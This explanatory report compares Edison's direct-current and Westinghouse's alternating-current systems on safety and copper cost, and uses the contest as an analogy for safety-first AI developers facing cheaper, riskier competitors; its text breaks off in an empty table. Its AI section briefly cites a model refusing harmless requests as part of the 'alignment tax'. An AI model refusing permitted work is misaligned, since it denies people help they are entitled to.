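# The war of the currents and safety-first AI: does the safer standard lose to a cheaper, riskier rival?

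## What were the two electrical systems, and why are they compared with AI?

The war of the currents was a contest among American electrical companies over whether power stations should sell direct or alternating current to the public. Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current at low voltage, through wires under the street. George Westinghouse and others sold alternating current, which ran along the street at high voltage and dropped to low voltage at the customer's building. Alternating current could reach more distant customers for less money, but its street wires could kill a person who touched them. The historian Thomas Hughes (1958), in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*, dates the fiercest years from 1888 to 1895, when large alternating-current generators started up at Niagara Falls.

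Alternating current won the war of the currents. The story can be read as a warning about artificial intelligence, in which a company builds the more careful product, tells everyone that the competing one is dangerous, and loses anyway. How well that warning applies depends on the details of both technologies.

### Voltage, current and the transformer

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes charge along a wire. Current, measured in amperes, is the rate at which the charge flows. Resistance, measured in ohms, is the wire's opposition to the flow. A higher voltage drives more current through a given resistance, including a human body, so a high-voltage wire is more dangerous to touch. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which electricity delivers energy, and equals voltage times current.

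Early power companies had to deal with energy lost as heat in their wires. This loss grows with the resistance and with the square of the current, according to *Why AC won the Electricity Wars*, an essay on The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology.

loss = current² × resistance

Suppose a station sends 10,000 watts down a line whose resistance is 0.1 ohm. At 100 volts the current is 100 amperes, and the line wastes 1,000 watts, a tenth of the power sent. Raising the voltage tenfold, to 1,000 volts, cuts the current to 10 amperes and the waste to 10 watts, a hundredth of what it was. A company that wanted to stay at 100 volts could reduce the waste by using much thicker wire, but copper was expensive.

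But 1,000 volts is too high for a bedside lamp, so the ideal system transmits electricity at high voltage and delivers it at low voltage. This requires a cheap way to change the voltage. Whether a transformer can do this depends on the kind of current. Direct current flows steadily in one direction, as it does from a battery, while alternating current reverses direction many times a second. A transformer consists of two separate coils of wire on one iron core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetizes the iron in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetism produces an alternating voltage in the second coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages, so if the first has ten times as many turns as the second, 1,000 volts go in and 100 come out. A steady direct current produces steady magnetism, which creates no voltage in the second coil. Transformers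 therefore don't work with direct current, and engineers of the 1880s had no equally simple substitute.

### Edison's system, 1882

Edison opened his first permanent central station (a plant that generates electricity for sale over wires) on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan on 4 September 1882. He copied the gas companies' business model, with one plant, mains under the street and a meter for each customer. According to Sulzberger's *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*, the station had six 27-ton steam-driven generators and enough capacity for 7,200 lamps, but on the first day it served only about 85 customers with about 400 lamps. Within a year it had 513 customers and about 10,000 lamps. Edison's crews had laid about 80,000 feet of underground conductors, made of pairs of half-round copper bars held apart with rope and insulated with beeswax, linseed oil and asphalt.

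Edison's system supplied direct current at 110 volts. According to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* (1992), an article in *Material History Review*, he chose that voltage because higher ones made the light of his bulb unsteady and the shock from a bare wire stronger. He feared that one serious accident would ruin his chance of getting electric light into homes. He also gave the system a fuse, a "safety wire" that cut off the circuit automatically. Safety was therefore one of the considerations in the design years before Edison had an alternating-current competitor.

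Because the voltage was low, one of Edison's 110-volt stations could not economically serve anyone much more than a mile away. The first district covered one square mile according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, or a quarter of a square mile according to *New Edison Photo*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE. *AC vs. DC*, an entry in the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, reports Edison's own estimate that lighting Manhattan below Central Park would take 36 stations. A later arrangement of two generators and three wires doubled the transmission voltage to 220, left the lamps at 110 and roughly tripled the area that one station could cover. That helped in dense cities but did little for a small town with customers scattered along a few miles of road.

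### Westinghouse's system, 1886

Westinghouse was a Pittsburgh inventor and manufacturer who had already succeeded with railroad brakes and signals. In March 1886 William Stanley, an engineer he backed, lit the main street of Great Barrington, Massachusetts, with alternating current. According to ETHW's *Alternating Current Electrification, 1886*, a generator in an old rubber mill supplied 500 volts, Stanley's men ran the wires along the elm trees, and six transformers in basements lowered the voltage to 100 for the lamps of twenty businesses. Stanley connected the transformers in parallel so customers could switch lamps on or off without others noticing. He also showed that the voltage could be raised, by taking it up to 3,000 volts and back down to 500.

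Westinghouse's first commercial station began operating in Buffalo on 30 November of the same year. Hughes points out that Westinghouse had invented none of the basic components. The transformer built on work by Lucien Gaulard and John Gibbs, the parallel connection came from the Hungarian firm Ganz, and the first experimental generators came from Siemens in Germany. Westinghouse's contribution was to combine them into a complete system and sell it. Westinghouse licensed Nikola Tesla's patents, for an alternating-current motor, only in July 1888, after the Buffalo station opened. Popular histories nevertheless often credit Tesla with the system, and ETHW's *AC vs. DC* describes it as based on his patents from the start.

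By then, the typical installation carried 1,000 volts in the street mains and 50 volts or less in the house, as Westinghouse described in a letter of December 1888 that ran as an advertisement (Westinghouse, in *Letter from Westinghouse Electric Co, George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post*). His customers therefore had a lower voltage indoors than Edison's did, provided that the transformer kept the street current out. Westinghouse promised that the street current could never "by any possibility" get in.

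Elihu Thomson, the chief inventor at the Thomson-Houston Electric Company, which competed with both men, was more cautious. Hughes notes that he advised against alternating current on safety grounds until he had found a protective device for the transformer. *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm* (Carlson, 1995) describes his design. Thomson put a fuse on the high-voltage side and connected the low-voltage side to the ground, so that if the two coils short-circuited, the dangerous current would run into the earth and away from the lamps.

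### Arc lighting

Many of the early deaths came from a third technology, arc lighting, which is easily confused with the other two. An arc lamp sends current across a gap between two carbon rods, producing a harsh, very bright light that suited streets and factories but was unbearable in a home. Lighting companies connected the lamps in series on a single loop, so their voltages added up. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (*North American Review*, 1889), Edison gave the example of forty lamps at fifty volts each, which made 2,000 volts. In New York these wires hung overhead in a tangle with telegraph, telephone and alarm lines, some of them abandoned and most of them poorly insulated. A telegraph worker could be killed by a normally harmless wire that had touched a high-voltage one streets away.

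Arc lighting could run on either direct or alternating current. Thomson-Houston built its early business on direct-current arc lamps, as Carlson recounts. Edison had a strong commercial motive to blame alternating current, yet he divided the lighting currents of 1889 into four classes and called three of them dangerous, including two kinds of direct current. He considered direct current harmless up to 200 volts, but steady direct current at 2,000 volts "dangerous to life". He said that unsteady direct current at 2,000 volts caused paralysis or death, and that alternating current at 1,000 volts or more caused instant death. Nearly all arc generators produced unsteady current because they were too crudely made to hold the voltage constant.

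Edison was a partisan and his classes are not a scientific finding, but they show why it is hard to compare the safety of his system with that of Westinghouse's, which differed in both the kind of current and the voltage. A death on a 2,000-volt arc circuit is good evidence about the danger of high voltage, but it is much weaker evidence about alternating current and has almost no bearing on the 50 volts inside a Westinghouse customer's house.

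### From Pearl Street to Niagara

Edison invented the low-voltage system and was the most famous opponent of the high-voltage one. Westinghouse, a manufacturer, staked his company on alternating current. Thomson-Houston, of Lynn, Massachusetts, sold both kinds of system and had the best sales organization of the three. Harold Brown, a New York electrical engineer, campaigned for legal limits on alternating current with help from Edison's laboratory.

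- September 1882: Edison opens the Pearl Street station.
- March to November 1886: Stanley lights Great Barrington, and Westinghouse opens the Buffalo station.
- 1887: Thomson-Houston starts to sell alternating-current lighting. At the end of the year Westinghouse has 68 alternating-current stations to Edison's 121 on direct current.
- June 1888: Brown attacks alternating current in a letter to the *New York Evening Post*.
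- October 1889: John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, dies in the overhead wires in front of a Manhattan crowd. Edison's article appears the next month.
- August 1890: New York State carries out the first execution by electric chair, with alternating current.
- April 1892: Financiers merge Edison's company with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sells alternating-current equipment.
- 1893: Westinghouse lights the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago and wins the main contract for the power station at Niagara Falls. General Electric gets the transmission line and its transformers.

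A trade count of February 1891, which Carlson reprints, lists 669 central stations for Thomson-Houston, 323 for Westinghouse and 202 for Edison. These are counts of each company's customers, and the Thomson-Houston figure probably mixes arc lighting with both kinds of indoor lighting, so they don't measure how one current did against the other. They do give some idea of how fast the business moved, since Westinghouse had gone from about half of Edison's number to well ahead of it in a little over three years.

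### The argument about AI

AI has been compared with early electricity before. Fortune (2024) likened present fears about AI to New Yorkers' fears of the electric wires over their heads. That comparison concerns how the public reacts to a new technology as a whole. The comparison in this report is narrower, because both sides in the 1880s were selling electric light and the choice was between a safer and a riskier way of supplying it. According to The Roots of Progress, the safety argument for direct current persuaded many people, but the system was "doomed from the start" by physics and economics.

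Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the alignment tax is the capability, money or time given up to make the system safe. For example, a model trained to refuse requests that might help a criminal may also refuse some harmless ones, which makes it less capable. Extra testing costs money, and postponing a release takes time. Edison faced a similar burden, because keeping the voltage low meant paying for extra copper and extra stations. He complained that his competitors used high voltage "solely to reduce investment in copper wire and real estate".

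A safety-first developer is an AI developer that says it will give up capability, revenue or time for the sake of safety, whether or not it keeps its word. Edison's case is a reason to define the term by what developers say. He seems to have believed his warnings about alternating current, though he also had a business to lose. In a private letter of November 1886, long before the public quarrel, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months.

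The argument under test has four premises:

1. The incumbent system, low-voltage direct current, was safer than its rival.
2. The rival was cheaper and could do more.
3. Buyers and officials did not pay for the extra safety.
4. AI development is alike in these respects.

If all four hold, a safety-first developer should expect to lose to a cheaper, more capable and riskier competitor. The first three are historical claims that evidence from the period can support or refute. Westinghouse and Edison disagreed about the first at the time. Westinghouse offered to prove to any competent expert the "vast superiority as to safety and economy" of alternating current. He pointed to the 50 volts in the house, but he also defended the street current. He maintained that people in ordinary health could withstand shocks of more than 1,000 volts, and that alternating current was less dangerous to life than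 direct current because its reversals kept it from decomposing the tissues. Edison wrote that alternating current at 1,000 volts killed instantly.

The third premise covers two ways of paying for safety. Customers can choose the more expensive product, or officials can require safety of every seller, so that no company gains by skipping it. The fourth premise requires that AI systems really differ in safety, that the alignment tax is large enough to affect sales, and that neither the market nor the government covers it.

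The conclusion is also ambiguous about whether the standard loses or the company behind it does. Edison's standard gave way to alternating current, but his company became part of General Electric, which sold alternating-current equipment as its competitors did. An AI company could likewise survive by dropping the careful design it was founded to build, or the design could outlive the company if competitors adopted it.

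## Was direct current safer than alternating current?

Edison and Westinghouse disagreed about safety partly because they were comparing different things, so both could be right. Edison talked mostly about the wires in the street, where he used 220 volts at most and Westinghouse used 1,000 or more. Westinghouse talked more about the wires in the house, where his voltage was lower. Harold Brown's animal experiments addressed another question, whether alternating current does more harm to a body than direct current of the same strength.

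### Equal shocks

The harm from a shock depends on how much current passes through the body, for how long and by what path. The current equals the voltage divided by the body's resistance, which varies widely. Fish and Geddes (2009), in *Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body*, put the resistance of the wet tissues inside the body at about 300 ohms. Each patch of skin touching a conductor usually adds between 1,000 and 100,000 ohms. Wet skin has less resistance than dry skin, so a person with dry hands may survive touching a wire that would kill them if their hands were wet.

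Nerve and muscle cells respond mainly to changes in voltage. Alternating current at 60 cycles a second, the modern American frequency, stimulates a muscle faster than it can relax, so it locks. The forearm muscles that close the hand are stronger than the ones that open it, so the hand clamps onto the wire. A tighter, sweatier grip lowers the resistance and lets in more current. With steady direct current, a person feels a jolt on touching the wire and another on letting go, but only warmth in between unless the voltage is fairly high.

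Alternating current is also worse for the heart. The main danger is ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated twitching of the heart muscle that stops circulation. The heart is most vulnerable during a brief part of each beat. An alternating-current shock that lasts longer than one beat will overlap it, but the jolt at the start or end of a direct-current shock may miss it.

Fish and Geddes give the following thresholds in milliamperes (thousandths of an ampere). They take the fibrillation and direct-current figures from a 1989 engineering paper.

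| Effect | Alternating current, 60 cycles | Direct current |
|---|---|---|
| Hand cannot let go | about 6 to 22, depending on the person | about 300 |
| Fibrillation, shock longer than 2 seconds | 50 | 150 |
| Fibrillation, shock shorter than 0.2 seconds | about 500 | about 500 |

In a long shock, it takes about three times as much direct current as alternating current to stop the heart, but in a very short shock there is no difference. The clamping effect matters because a person who can't let go gets a longer shock. Animal experiments suggest that the fibrillation threshold falls with the square root of the duration, so a shock that lasts four times as long needs only half the current to cause fibrillation.

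The danger of alternating current also depended on its frequency. Tesla Universe, an online archive, reproduces an account of experiments on dogs by a researcher named Tatum. In those experiments, current that alternated 4,500 times a second was less deadly than steady current from a battery, and much less deadly than current that alternated a few hundred times a second. Commercial lighting current, which Edison described as reversing about a hundred times a second, alternated too slowly to be safer in this way.

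Experimenters in the 1880s came close to the modern ratio. Arthur Kennelly, the electrician at Edison's laboratory, estimated in *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to New York World, August 20th, 1888* that alternating current was on average two and a half to three times as fatal to dogs as direct current. Killing a dog within thirty seconds took 300 to 700 volts of direct current, but only 100 to 250 volts of alternating current. Kennelly's employer had a stake in the result, but Edison could also quote the French scientist d'Arsonval, who had found that alternating current killed animals above 120 volts, while direct current at 420 volts killed only if he interrupted it repeatedly. Westinghouse was wrong to claim that alternating current was the less dangerous of the two.

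### Brown's animals

Brown's experiments were weaker evidence than Kennelly's averages, and some of them didn't compare the currents at all. The work began in Edison's laboratory. *Technical Note, Arthur Edwin Kennelly, July 9th, 1888*, in the Edison archive, describes tests on two dogs, both of which died after shocks at 800 volts. The first died some minutes after a two-second shock that Kennelly recorded as "applied direct". The second died after three seconds of alternating current, having survived one second of direct current and two seconds of alternating current at 290 volts. The alternating current reversed only 11 to 17 times a second, far more slowly than a commercial supply.

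On 30 July, Brown gave a public demonstration at Columbia College in New York. *The Cruel Animal Testing Behind Thomas Edison's Quest to Show the Dangers* (Kean, 2021) describes his subject as a 76-pound Newfoundland mix. The dog survived repeated shocks of direct current at up to 1,000 volts, then died from alternating current at about 300. Critics objected that the earlier shocks might have weakened it. P. H. Van der Weyde attacked the experiments in a paper to the National Electric Light Association, a trade body. Kennelly wrote a long rebuttal, *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to Electrical Review (N.Y. City)*, but called Van der Weyde's remarks on what could be deduced from this dog "undeniable". Hughes notes that the association's members resolved unanimously that neither current was dangerous. Van der Weyde's argument did not require going nearly that far, and the position was absurd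 for an industry whose linemen were dying.

Four days later, Brown tried to answer the objection by killing three fresh dogs with alternating current. *Electric Death for Dogs*, in the New York Sun, reported that five seconds was enough to kill even the strongest. These dogs had not already been weakened, but Brown gave them no direct-current shocks, so the test could not compare the two currents.

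His opponents also objected that dogs "weighed less than a man", as Brown recounted in a circular that the archive lists as *Publication, Harold P Brown, December 1888*. He had answered them on 5 December with two calves and a horse. The notes of that day, *Technical Note, Arthur Edwin Kennelly, Harold P Brown, December 6th, 1888*, include several failures:

- The first calf weighed 124½ pounds. It received a 30-second shock from a transformer whose output collapsed from 1,100 volts to 100 on contact, and it got up nine minutes later. Alternating current at 770 volts for eight seconds then killed it.
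- The second calf, of 145 pounds, died after five seconds of alternating current.
- The horse weighed 1,230 pounds. It survived a momentary shock, a five-second shock and a fifteen-second one, then died in a 25-second shock at a higher voltage. The voltmeter had broken, so the experimenters judged the voltage by the glow of a row of lamps.

The experiments showed that alternating current could kill a large animal at a voltage below that of the street mains. Nobody tried direct current on any of these animals, so the experiments did not help establish which current was safer.

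Westinghouse reasonably objected to Brown's use of electrodes. Brown had clipped the calves' hair and pressed soaked sponges to the forehead and the spine, so that a large current reached vital organs. Westinghouse argued that accidental shocks usually enter through a hand and would need several thousand volts to do the same damage. The evidence from the horse gives his argument some support. The electrodes were on its forelegs, its resistance was 11,000 ohms against 1,300 for the second calf, and it took far longer to kill.

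A current that enters through one hand and leaves through the other hand or a foot crosses the chest. *The Dangers of Electricity*, an 1895 medical article, describes experiments on cats in which a current too weak to do much harm across the skull always killed when it crossed the chest, stopping the heart before the breathing.

Westinghouse also cited survivors as evidence of safety. People could survive high voltages. *Technical Note, Arthur Edwin Kennelly, July 12th, 1888* describes someone in Edison's own laboratory who briefly touched terminals at 1,200 volts with dry hands, then had dizziness, a headache and two small scars. Westinghouse's most striking example was a wireman who lost consciousness with his hand on a 1,000-volt alternating circuit, where it stayed for three minutes. Westinghouse offered this as proof of safety, but it sounds more as if the man could not let go.

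### The street wires

A rough calculation helps separate the effect of voltage from that of the type of current. Suppose a person with damp skin has a total resistance of 2,000 ohms and stays in contact for more than two seconds. The last column gives the fibrillation thresholds from Fish and Geddes.

| Wire | Voltage | Current through the body | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse street main | 1,000, alternating | 500 mA | 50 mA |
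| Edison street main | 220, direct | 110 mA | 150 mA |
| Westinghouse house wire | 50, alternating | 25 mA | 50 mA |
| Edison lamp wire | 110, direct | 55 mA | 150 mA |

A shock from Westinghouse's main is ten times the threshold for alternating current, while one from Edison's is below the threshold for direct current. If Westinghouse had sent direct current down the same wire, the shock would still have been more than three times the direct-current threshold. The table probably understates the danger of the high-voltage wire, because skin breaks down at 500 volts and above, which lowers its resistance. Edison was willing to let others use direct current at 600 or 700 volts if it was steady, which by the same calculation could also kill and was much more dangerous than his own low-voltage mains.

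Overhead wires made high voltage more dangerous by bringing it within reach of people who didn't know it was there. *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, November 7th, 1889* describes a death in Buffalo in February 1888. A broken telephone wire had fallen across a Westinghouse wire carrying 1,000 volts and trailed into the snow, where it knocked down a horse. Isaac Horton, a railway porter who came to help, took hold of the bridle and died. Brown added that a similar fault on an arc circuit would usually have put out some lamps or lowered the voltage, alerting the station or reducing the danger, whereas an alternating-current station had no way of detecting it.

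Edison's conductors lay underground, but he opposed the obvious remedy of burying everyone else's too. He argued that insulation would decay and let high-voltage current escape into neighbouring telephone and low-voltage wires, which would carry it indoors. As evidence, he cited an accident on his own network at William and Wall Streets, where crossed wires at only 110 volts had melted several feet of iron pipe and the paving stones around it. No customer was hurt, but the accident shows that a low-voltage system could release a great deal of energy in the wrong place.

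Brown was less consistent. In the letter that opened his campaign in June 1888 (archived under the wrong year as *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post, June 5th, 1889*), he conceded that burying the arc-light wires would "largely diminish the risk", but wrote that burying alternating-current wires would only increase the danger in houses. In October 1889, New York Health Department experts tested nine alternating-current circuits, four of them underground, and measured between 150 and 600 volts between each circuit and the earth, even though the insulation had passed earlier tests. Brown said this leakage was more than enough to kill, but his account gives only the voltage, not the current that could have flowed through a person. Burial kept wires away from linemen and pedestrians but did not make them harmless. *The Dangers of Electricity* mentions two cases in Britain in which badly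 insulated underground wires killed horses in the street.

### The wires in the home

Westinghouse compared the 50 volts his system used indoors with "about 230" for Edison's. That was unfair to Edison, whose lamps ran at 110 volts. The 220 to 230 volts was measured between the two outer wires of his three-wire system. Westinghouse's lamps still ran at less than half the voltage of Edison's, and he said that nobody touching his system's indoor wires would notice the current.

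He was probably right about people with dry hands. For someone with damp hands, the calculation above gives 25 milliamperes of alternating current, which is too little to cause fibrillation but enough to clamp nearly anyone's hand shut. It could also stop their breathing. Fish and Geddes cite experiments on volunteers in which a little over 18 milliamperes across the chest stopped breathing for as long as the shock lasted. Edison's lamp wire would drive 55 milliamperes of direct current through the same person, well below the direct-current thresholds for both clamping and fibrillation. So Westinghouse's lower voltage roughly made up for the more dangerous type of current, but Edison's house wiring was still safer under some conditions.

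The alternating system also carried the risk that street current would get through the transformer. Brown wrote that only a thin layer of cotton or silk separated the two coils, and that lightning or a little moisture could bridge it. Westinghouse's assurance that this could never happen was indefensible, as Elihu Thomson's work on a protective device had already implied. Such a fault would have put 1,000 volts on a lamp that the family was used to touching. But Westinghouse said in his published 1889 reply to Edison that alternating current had not killed anyone at home.

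For householders, fire was probably a greater concern than shock. *The Dangers of Electricity* describes fire from defective insulation as the main hazard of house wires at 200 volts, then the limit under British regulations. Direct current was no safer than alternating current in this respect, and Westinghouse blamed it for several fires.

### Counting the dead

Brown collected reports of deaths from newspapers and correspondents, and sent Edison his totals in *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889*. Edison's article appeared the following month. A New York correspondent then compiled a tally from what he called official records, and the Auckland Star reprinted it in *Deaths from Electricity* in February 1890. The counts disagree largely because they cover different things.

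| Who counted | Deaths | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, October 1889 | 10 in 1886, 19 in 1887, 42 in 1888 | All electric lighting |
| Edison, November 1889 | "nearly one hundred" | High-voltage lighting of every kind |
| Brown, November 1889 | 40 | High-voltage alternating current |
| Brown, by 1890, according to Hughes | 30 | Alternating current |
| Westinghouse's agents, according to Hughes | 1 possible | Their check of Brown's thirty |
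| *Electrical Engineer*, a trade magazine | 2 at most | Westinghouse installations |
| Auckland Star, February 1890 | 116 | Electric-lighting wires since 1880 |
| Westinghouse, reply to Edison, 1889 | 5, against 87 from streetcars and gas | Accidental deaths in one year |

In the 1890 tally, 62 of the 116 deaths came from "pulsating" current, the unsteady direct current of arc lighting, and 44 came from alternating current. Edison cited his hundred deaths right after saying that alternating current through any living body meant instant death, so a reader could easily have concluded that alternating current had caused them all. Alternating current did not always kill instantly, either, since Brown's horse had survived three shocks from it.

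Brown's figures for alternating current don't agree with one another, and he treated the rise in all deaths as proof of its danger even though the whole industry was growing quickly. The list he enclosed with his October letter is more informative than the totals. It attributes ten of its eighteen deaths to alternating current. One of the ten was on a Westinghouse circuit. Most of the others died on arc-light circuits, and at least five of the eighteen were members of the public, including a child and two fruit dealers. No entry names an Edison low-voltage wire, but Brown was Edison's ally, so his list is weak evidence that those wires killed no one.

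Westinghouse's defence was misleading in a different way. Finding only one or two deaths on his own company's circuits did not refute a claim about alternating current in general, since other companies used it too. That count also looks low, because Brown had named both Horton in Buffalo and a telephone lineman in St. Louis. The comparison with streetcars and gas ignored how many more people encountered those every day. The figure of five deaths in a year is hard to reconcile with the 1890 tally of 25 in two years in New York alone, nearly all from alternating current.

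But that tally may not be independent evidence. The correspondent wrote for the London *Daily News*, and Brown had sent the same paper his figure of forty a few months earlier. The British *Electrician* alleged that interested parties had deliberately spread exaggerated reports. Others thought the true number was higher, around 200. Nobody calculated deaths per lamp, per mile of wire or per customer, so the counts cannot give a death rate for either system.

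### The size and source of the margin

A better estimate comes from physiology, by comparing the current through a person's body with the threshold at which that kind of current causes fibrillation. In a long shock to the same damp-skinned person, the current relative to its threshold was about fourteen times as high from Westinghouse's street main as from Edison's. The higher voltage accounts for a factor of about four and a half, and the kind of current for a factor of three. In a very short shock, the factor of three disappears and only the voltage matters. These figures compare electrical exposure, and the difference in deaths could have been larger or smaller.

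Burying the mains also made Edison's system safer, though nobody measured by how much. Edison attributed New York's unusual number of deaths to its having more wires per square mile than any other American city, which suggests that the crowded overhead wires were as much to blame as the current in them. Arc lighting is the best test of how much safety direct current provided by itself. It ran at thousands of volts, mostly on overhead wires, and in the 1890 tally its pulsating direct current had killed more people than alternating current had. Steady direct current had a better record. Brown knew of few victims and thought it could be safe even at high voltage if properly operated, though he wanted to prohibit any circuit with more than fifty arc lamps. Low voltage and buried mains gave Edison's customers most of their protection. Inside the house, where Westinghouse's voltage was also low,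 Edison's system was only slightly safer.

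## Why was alternating current cheaper?

The low voltage and buried mains that protected Edison's customers both cost money. Burying the mains meant digging up streets, and low voltage required an amount of copper that rose steeply with the distance from the station to its customers. The transformer let companies that sold alternating current avoid most of that copper cost.

### The copper rule

Suppose a station sends power P at voltage V to customers at a distance L, and its owners will accept losing a fraction f of the power as heat. The current in the line is P/V. The loss is the current squared times the resistance, so the highest resistance they can tolerate is

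R = f × V² / P

A wire's resistance grows with its length and shrinks as its cross-section, A, gets larger. The circuit needs one wire out and another back, so R = 2ρL/A, where ρ is a constant for copper. Combining the two expressions gives the cross-section:

A = 2 × ρ × L × P / (f × V²)

The weight of the copper is the cross-section times the total length, 2L, times the density:

weight = 4 × density × ρ × P × L² / (f × V²)

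For a given power and fraction lost, the weight of copper varies with the square of the distance and inversely with the square of the voltage. A line twice as long needs four times the copper, because its wire must also have twice the cross-section to keep the same resistance.

Sending 10 kilowatts over one kilometre at 110 volts takes a current of about 91 amperes. For no more than a tenth of the power to be lost on the way, the line's resistance must be at most 0.121 ohm, which requires two copper rods 19 millimetres across, weighing 5.1 tonnes in total. At 1,100 volts the current is 9.1 amperes and the line can have a hundred times the resistance for the same loss, so two copper wires less than 2 millimetres across, weighing 51 kilograms in total, are enough.

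The price of copper made this worse for Edison. It rose from 10 cents a pound in 1886 to 20 cents in 1888, after a French syndicate cornered the market, according to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*. The copper would have risen in cost from about $1,120 to $2,250 for the 110-volt line, and from $11 to $22 for the 1,100-volt line.

### Feeders and a third wire

Edison had run into the problem before he had any customers. The biography *Thomas Alva Edison* describes his dismay when his staff worked out, block by block, how much copper the first district would need. In August 1880 he applied for a patent on a partial solution that divided the conductors into mains and feeders. The mains ran past the customers, and the feeders, which had no lamps on them, connected the station to points along the mains.

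All the lamps on a main need nearly the same voltage, or the near ones burn too brightly and the far ones too dimly. A feeder can lose more voltage, since the loss affects every lamp beyond it equally. In his patent, Edison suggests a drop of about 5 percent in the mains, too small for a customer to notice, and perhaps 15 percent in the feeders, depending on the local prices of copper and power. By the copper rule, tripling the permitted loss cuts the copper to a third. According to the biography, the saving was seven-eighths of the cost of the main conductors.

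The three-wire system, which Edison introduced in 1883, raised the voltage to 220 by connecting two generators in series. A middle wire ran from the point where the generators joined, and each lamp was connected between this wire and one of the outer wires, so it received 110 volts. When equal numbers of lamps were lit on the two sides, the current passed through a lamp on one side and then a lamp on the other, and the middle wire carried none. Otherwise, the middle wire carried the difference between the currents on the two sides.

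At double the voltage, the two outer wires need a quarter of the copper of a two-wire system, or an eighth each. A middle wire of the same size adds another eighth, bringing the total to three-eighths, a saving of 62.5 percent. Edison wrote this calculation in the margin of a letter from one of his engineers (Andrews, in *Letter from William Symes Andrews to Thomas Alva Edison*, 1883). A year later, an essay from his machine works gave the saving as 63 to 69 percent (Guimaraes, in *Essay, Edison Machine Works, Henry Guimaraes*). A middle wire of half the size would give about the higher figure.

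With the same weight of copper per lamp, a three-wire line could run about 1.6 times as far as a two-wire line, so a station could cover about 2.7 times the area, close to the tripling that ETHW reports. *The Battle of the Systems* gives the three-wire system a radius of about six miles, which is hard to believe. If one mile was the economic limit for two wires, a six-mile three-wire line would take about thirteen times as much copper per lamp as a one-mile two-wire line.

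Even the people selling Edison's low-voltage system could see that saving copper required higher voltages. The company could have kept adding wires, and in October 1889 it compared the costs of systems with two to seven wires (Leonard, in *Cost Estimate, United Edison Manufacturing Co, Harry Ward Leonard*). By the same arithmetic, seven equal wires need less than a tenth of the copper of two, but they put 660 volts between the outermost pair. The company's president, Edward Johnson, had already been excited about a bolder plan in November 1886, a new Edison system whose mains would be only 37½ percent the size of Westinghouse's (Johnson, in *Letter from Edward Hibberd Johnson to Thomas Alva Edison*). A third wire reduces copper to the same three-eighths, so the plan must have involved voltages at least as high as Westinghouse's.

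### Copper, land and poles

Edison complained that competitors used high voltage only to save on copper and real estate. He gave the example of an arc-lighting circuit with forty lamps at 2,000 volts. He calculated that splitting it into four circuits of ten lamps would reduce the voltage on each to 500 but take two and a half times as much copper.

He did not show his working. Lamps in series all carry the same current, so he probably kept the wire as thick as before and counted the extra length of four separate loops. In that case the line losses would also rise two and a half times, and preventing this with thicker wire would take about six times the original amount of copper. Edison dismissed the difference as simply a question of investment. It was, but his competitors' customers were trying to avoid that investment.

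He was right about land too. The natural place for a station is the middle of its district, where land is expensive. A company using high voltage could put its generators in a cheap building on the outskirts. A low-voltage station there would be twice as far from its most distant customers as one in the middle, and would need four times as much copper to reach them.

Some of the saving came from hanging wires on poles, which had nothing to do with the kind of current. At the end of 1887, the Edison Electric Light Company's *A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*, a pamphlet for prospective buyers, quoted $8.85 a lamp for underground conductors in Denver, including laying them. It put the copper for an Edison system in Minneapolis at $2.40 a lamp. These are different cities, but the gap suggests that burying the wires cost more than the copper in them. In an 1888 note, Johnson argued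 that where the law forbade overhead wires, going underground would bankrupt an alternating-current company and leave Edison's three-wire system as "the only commercial method" (Johnson, in *Letter from Edward Hibberd Johnson to Thomas Alva Edison*).

Westinghouse's pricing also helped make alternating current cheaper. His sales agents boasted that he had entered the business late, learned from others' experience and spent little on experiments, and that he would share the savings with customers. By March 1887 someone in the Edison organization was circulating his price list with a complaint that he was undercutting them (Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Cost Estimate, Westinghouse Electric Co, March 1887*).

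### The cost of the transformers

Alternating current saved copper, but the buyer also had to pay for transformers and the power they wasted. The Edison company argued that these expenses cancelled the entire saving. In its Minneapolis comparison, Westinghouse's system used about 8.5 pounds of copper per lamp and Edison's about 14, but transformers added $1.50 a lamp, which brought Westinghouse's total to $2.94 against Edison's $2.40. The company thought the $1.50 figure was generous to Westinghouse, since William Stanley had recently told a Boston audience to allow $3.

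The company's figures for wasted power are less convincing. It put total losses at 14.7 percent for its own system and 35.3 percent for Westinghouse's. Transformers account for only 4.8 points of Westinghouse's total, and his smaller line losses nearly offset them. Almost all the difference comes from the assumption that Westinghouse's generators wasted 30 percent of the power they received and Edison's only 10. Edison had made the same assumption in November 1886, the month Westinghouse's first commercial station opened (Edison, in *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Edward Hibberd Johnson*), so it can hardly have come from long experience with the machines.

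A better objection was that a transformer wastes power all day, because its iron core needs magnetizing even when no lamps are on. An observer who reported to the Edison company on Westinghouse's station in Trenton found that the current peaked at 98 amperes and never fell below 30, even in the small hours. The 50-volt lamps were also a drawback, because by the copper rule the wires from the transformer to the lamps needed nearly five times as much copper as 110-volt wires of the same length. The only way to limit this was to put a transformer close to every few customers.

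Edison also argued, in a list of objections he wrote for himself, that alternating current needed at least 5,000 volts to do the work of 2,000 volts of direct current (Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Technical Note, October 1886*). He was about right, because he measured from the peak in one direction to the peak in the other. An alternating current that delivers the same power as a steady 2,000 volts peaks at roughly 2,800 volts in each direction. This makes the wires harder to insulate, but it does not reduce the saving in copper.

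The pamphlet's prices allow a rough estimate of where the advantage lay. The table assumes copper at 17 cents a pound, a 10 percent loss in the line, and lamps that use 50 watts each. The last column includes the cost of transformers, at $1.50 to $3 a lamp.

| Distance from station | Two wires, 110 volts | Three wires, 110/220 volts | Alternating current, 1,100 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
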